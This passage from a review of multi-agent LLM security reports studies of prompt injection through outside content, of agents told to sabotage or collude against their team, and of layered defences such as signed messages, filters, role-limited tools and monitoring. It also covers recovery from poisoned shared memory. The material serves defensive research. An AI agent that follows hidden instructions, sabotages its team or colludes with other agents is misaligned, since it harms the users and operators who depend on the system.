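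Hagag and colleagues tested only malicious users, not hidden instructions in outside content or hostile agents within the team. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues tested both in *TAMAS* (2025), using four-agent teams in news, education, finance, healthcare and law. They ran ten models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, in three AutoGen designs: a central orchestrator, agents that take turns in a fixed order, and agents that choose who goes next.

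Averaged over the ten models, a hidden instruction in outside content succeeded 27.4% of the time with the central orchestrator, 56.4% with the fixed order and 51.8% when agents chose their successors. The orchestrator gave little protection against an agent told to sabotage the work, and such agents succeeded 44% to 47% of the time in all three designs. Two colluding agents succeeded much less often, partly because the test required both to complete their malicious tasks.

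A central orchestrator was therefore the safest of the three against outside instructions, although a star with specialists had been the riskiest design when a user made harmful requests in the browser. The choice of topology thus depends on which attacker a developer expects. The orchestrator's advantage may also come partly from agents trying to follow hidden instructions and failing. With GPT-4o, the instructions succeeded in 8% of tests, while the judge classed 2% as refusals and the other 90% as failed attempts.

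The software framework can also distort comparisons between topologies. Kavathekar and colleagues report higher safety scores for CrewAI than for AutoGen, which they attribute to CrewAI assigning tasks in advance. For the orchestrator designs, that difference depends on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which refused far more often in CrewAI. Across the other six models tested in both frameworks, the average safety score was 30.5 out of 100 for CrewAI's orchestrator and 30.9 for AutoGen's Magentic-One.

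### What each general defence leaves open

Least privilege limits what a hijacked agent can do by itself. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that software outside the model must enforce these limits, because the text an agent reads cannot establish what the agent is allowed to do. Even a model that always tries to help may follow an instruction from the wrong source if it sounds helpful. The limits must cover both the tools each agent has and what it may ask other agents to do, as the setup-script example showed.

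With provenance, the line about the script would still carry the label "from a web page", and the software could refuse to run the script. Every summary and plan has to keep that label. A label that names only the last sender did little by itself against self-copying prompts. A strict rule might also block almost all of the coder's work on the new library, because most of it depends on the library's web documentation.

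Isolation keeps information and powers apart. Jing and colleagues identify five boundaries where it can break down: between the user and the agent, the agent and its tools, a decision and its execution, one agent and another, and the whole system and its surroundings. Separate memories, for example, can stop a poisoned note from reaching every agent. But in the star designs that Hagag and colleagues tested, strong isolation hid the purpose of harmful requests from the specialist agents. A possible compromise is to show each specialist the user's original request while restricting messages from other agents, though Hagag and colleagues did not test this in a star.

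Restricting which agents may message which others can remove an attack route, as ControlValve does, but not if the agents need that route for their work. Yang and colleagues describe newer methods that estimate which connections matter most for security and protect those first. It is unclear how well these estimates transfer to other tasks and attacks.

Human approval is most useful before an action that nobody can undo, such as sending money or deleting an account. As Ash's reset of its email account showed, the request should go to someone with authority over what is at risk, and it should include the source of the proposed action. Nobody could have approved each of the 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's board, so a developer has to choose a few actions that require approval. An attacker can then try to do harm through actions that don't require it.

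### Four defences in one system

Each of these defences leaves a gap, which is the argument for combining them. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four defences together on a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. Across 14 kinds of attack, with 50 malicious inputs for each, they report that the overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%.

The table shows the success rate for each attack route. The starting point is a system protected only by instructions in the agents' prompts.

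| Defence | User's request | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters on what enters and leaves each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring for unusual message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
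| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

No single defence worked well on every route, so the results support using several, though the size of the improvement is less certain. Each kind of attack had the same number of inputs, so the bottom row should average about 3.2%, not 4.2%. That discrepancy is small, but two results for messages between agents are harder to explain. The filters checked every message for instructions, yet the rate for this route was still 31%. Signatures cut it to 2.8%, which Paul and Nandy attribute to attackers being unable to forge them. But a hijacked agent can sign its own harmful message without forging anything, so the reduction may depend on how the test inserted its messages.

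Paul and Nandy presented the work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, but the three models they tested date from 2024. For each kind of attack, they report the highest success rate among the three models. They revised the malicious inputs to get past the original prompt instructions, but did not revise them again when testing the four defences. They acknowledge that an attacker who adapts could succeed more often, and cite a review of 78 studies in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

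The defences added only 225 milliseconds to a workflow with 15 messages, or 4.7% of its running time. False alarms could be a larger cost. The filter wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless material, so if it checks each of the 15 messages once and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.023)^{15} \approx 29\%$$

If a false alarm stops the work, nearly three in ten ordinary runs would need attention. Paul and Nandy do not report how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed, so we can't tell from their results whether the extra security was worth the false alarms.

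### Cleaning up after an attack

Some attacks will get through even with several defences. Yang and colleagues point out that stopping an attack from spreading doesn't repair what it has already changed, and they find far less research on recovery than on spread. Prevention and containment also receive more direct testing than recovery.

The earlier example of the company upgrading its software library shows why recovery is difficult. Suppose someone discovers the false setup instruction and blocks the web page. The reader's notes may still contain the instruction, the orchestrator may have saved it in a plan, and the coder may have run the script and exposed an access key. The company has to find every copy and everything derived from it, cancel the key, repair the affected files and check that the system is safe again. If the coder has created other agents, the company also has to check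 their instructions and permissions.

Deleting the original malicious note is not enough to undo an attack, because a later agent may have rewritten its content in different words. Jing and colleagues note that recovery is much harder when agents share memory than in a single-agent system. Developers can make recovery easier by recording which agent wrote each memory and which earlier text that agent used. Restoring an old backup is simpler, but it discards legitimate work done since the attack and cannot recall a leaked key or a sent email.

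Evaluators should also test recovery separately, because an attack can resurface nearly two days later, as it did in Emergence World 2. They should start new tasks that use the repaired memory and check whether the attacker's instruction reappears.

### What current tests leave out

Of the 44 security evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, 42 test an attack or a failure, but only 16 of those also test a defence. Few separate the effect of interaction between agents from other causes. Single-agent tests are rare, as the opening section explained. In addition, 36 evaluations cover failures that have no meaningful single-agent version, and only 12 of these evaluations change or remove the relation between agents that they are meant to study.

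Yang and colleagues found 13 evaluations that calculated attack success rates without a common definition. Suppose an attack takes over two of a team's six agents in 60 out of 100 runs and none in the rest. The success rate is 60% if counted per run and 20% if counted per agent. If the attacker was trying to steal a file and no file left the system, a researcher who counted only stolen files could correctly report 0%.

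A record of the whole run can also leave the cause of a failure unclear. Twenty evaluations kept such records, but only one reported an explicit graph of how events depended on one another. An agent might read a malicious message and then leak a file for an unrelated reason. Researchers can test whether the message caused the leak by replaying the run without the message and checking whether the leak still happens.

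Only 18 of the 44 evaluations state exactly how many agents took part, and only 32 identify the models. One administrator controlled the system even in the two evaluations where membership could change, unlike on a board such as Moltbook.

### The case for a single agent

A single agent has no other agents to deceive it and no shared memory to clean up, though a malicious page can still mislead it. A team is more secure only when the division between agents blocks something a single agent could do, as it did with the network-testing tool in the experiments by Lupinacci and colleagues.

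The performance argument for using one agent has also become stronger. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require combining several facts. It tested three model families and gave each system the same number of reasoning tokens. The single agent matched or beat the teams unless it had serious trouble using the information in its context window.

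*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) attributes the theory behind this result to Tran and Kiela. If $A$ is the correct answer, $D$ the documents and $S$ a summary made only from those documents, then

$$I(A;S) \le I(A;D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot reveal more about the answer than the documents behind it, so each handoff can lose information but never add any. In practice, a model may overlook a fact in a long document that it would notice in a short summary. A team can therefore win when the material is too much for one agent to use well.

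Other comparisons found similar results. *PACE* (2026) cites one with 23 models and 5,500 runs, in which debate often did no better than majority voting, and sometimes worse, when both could generate the same amount of text. In another, agents used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens to reach consensus as a single agent used to correct itself, without improving accuracy.

The best counterexamples come from carefully divided work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* describes a system that completed a million-step task without an error by making each step a separate subtask, a result no single agent could approach. It also cites a test in which an expert-designed division of the work raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 on a task with a lot of context. Six automated multi-agent frameworks failed the same task. On almost everything else in that test, they did worse than sampling one model several times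 and taking the most common answer, often at more than ten times the cost.
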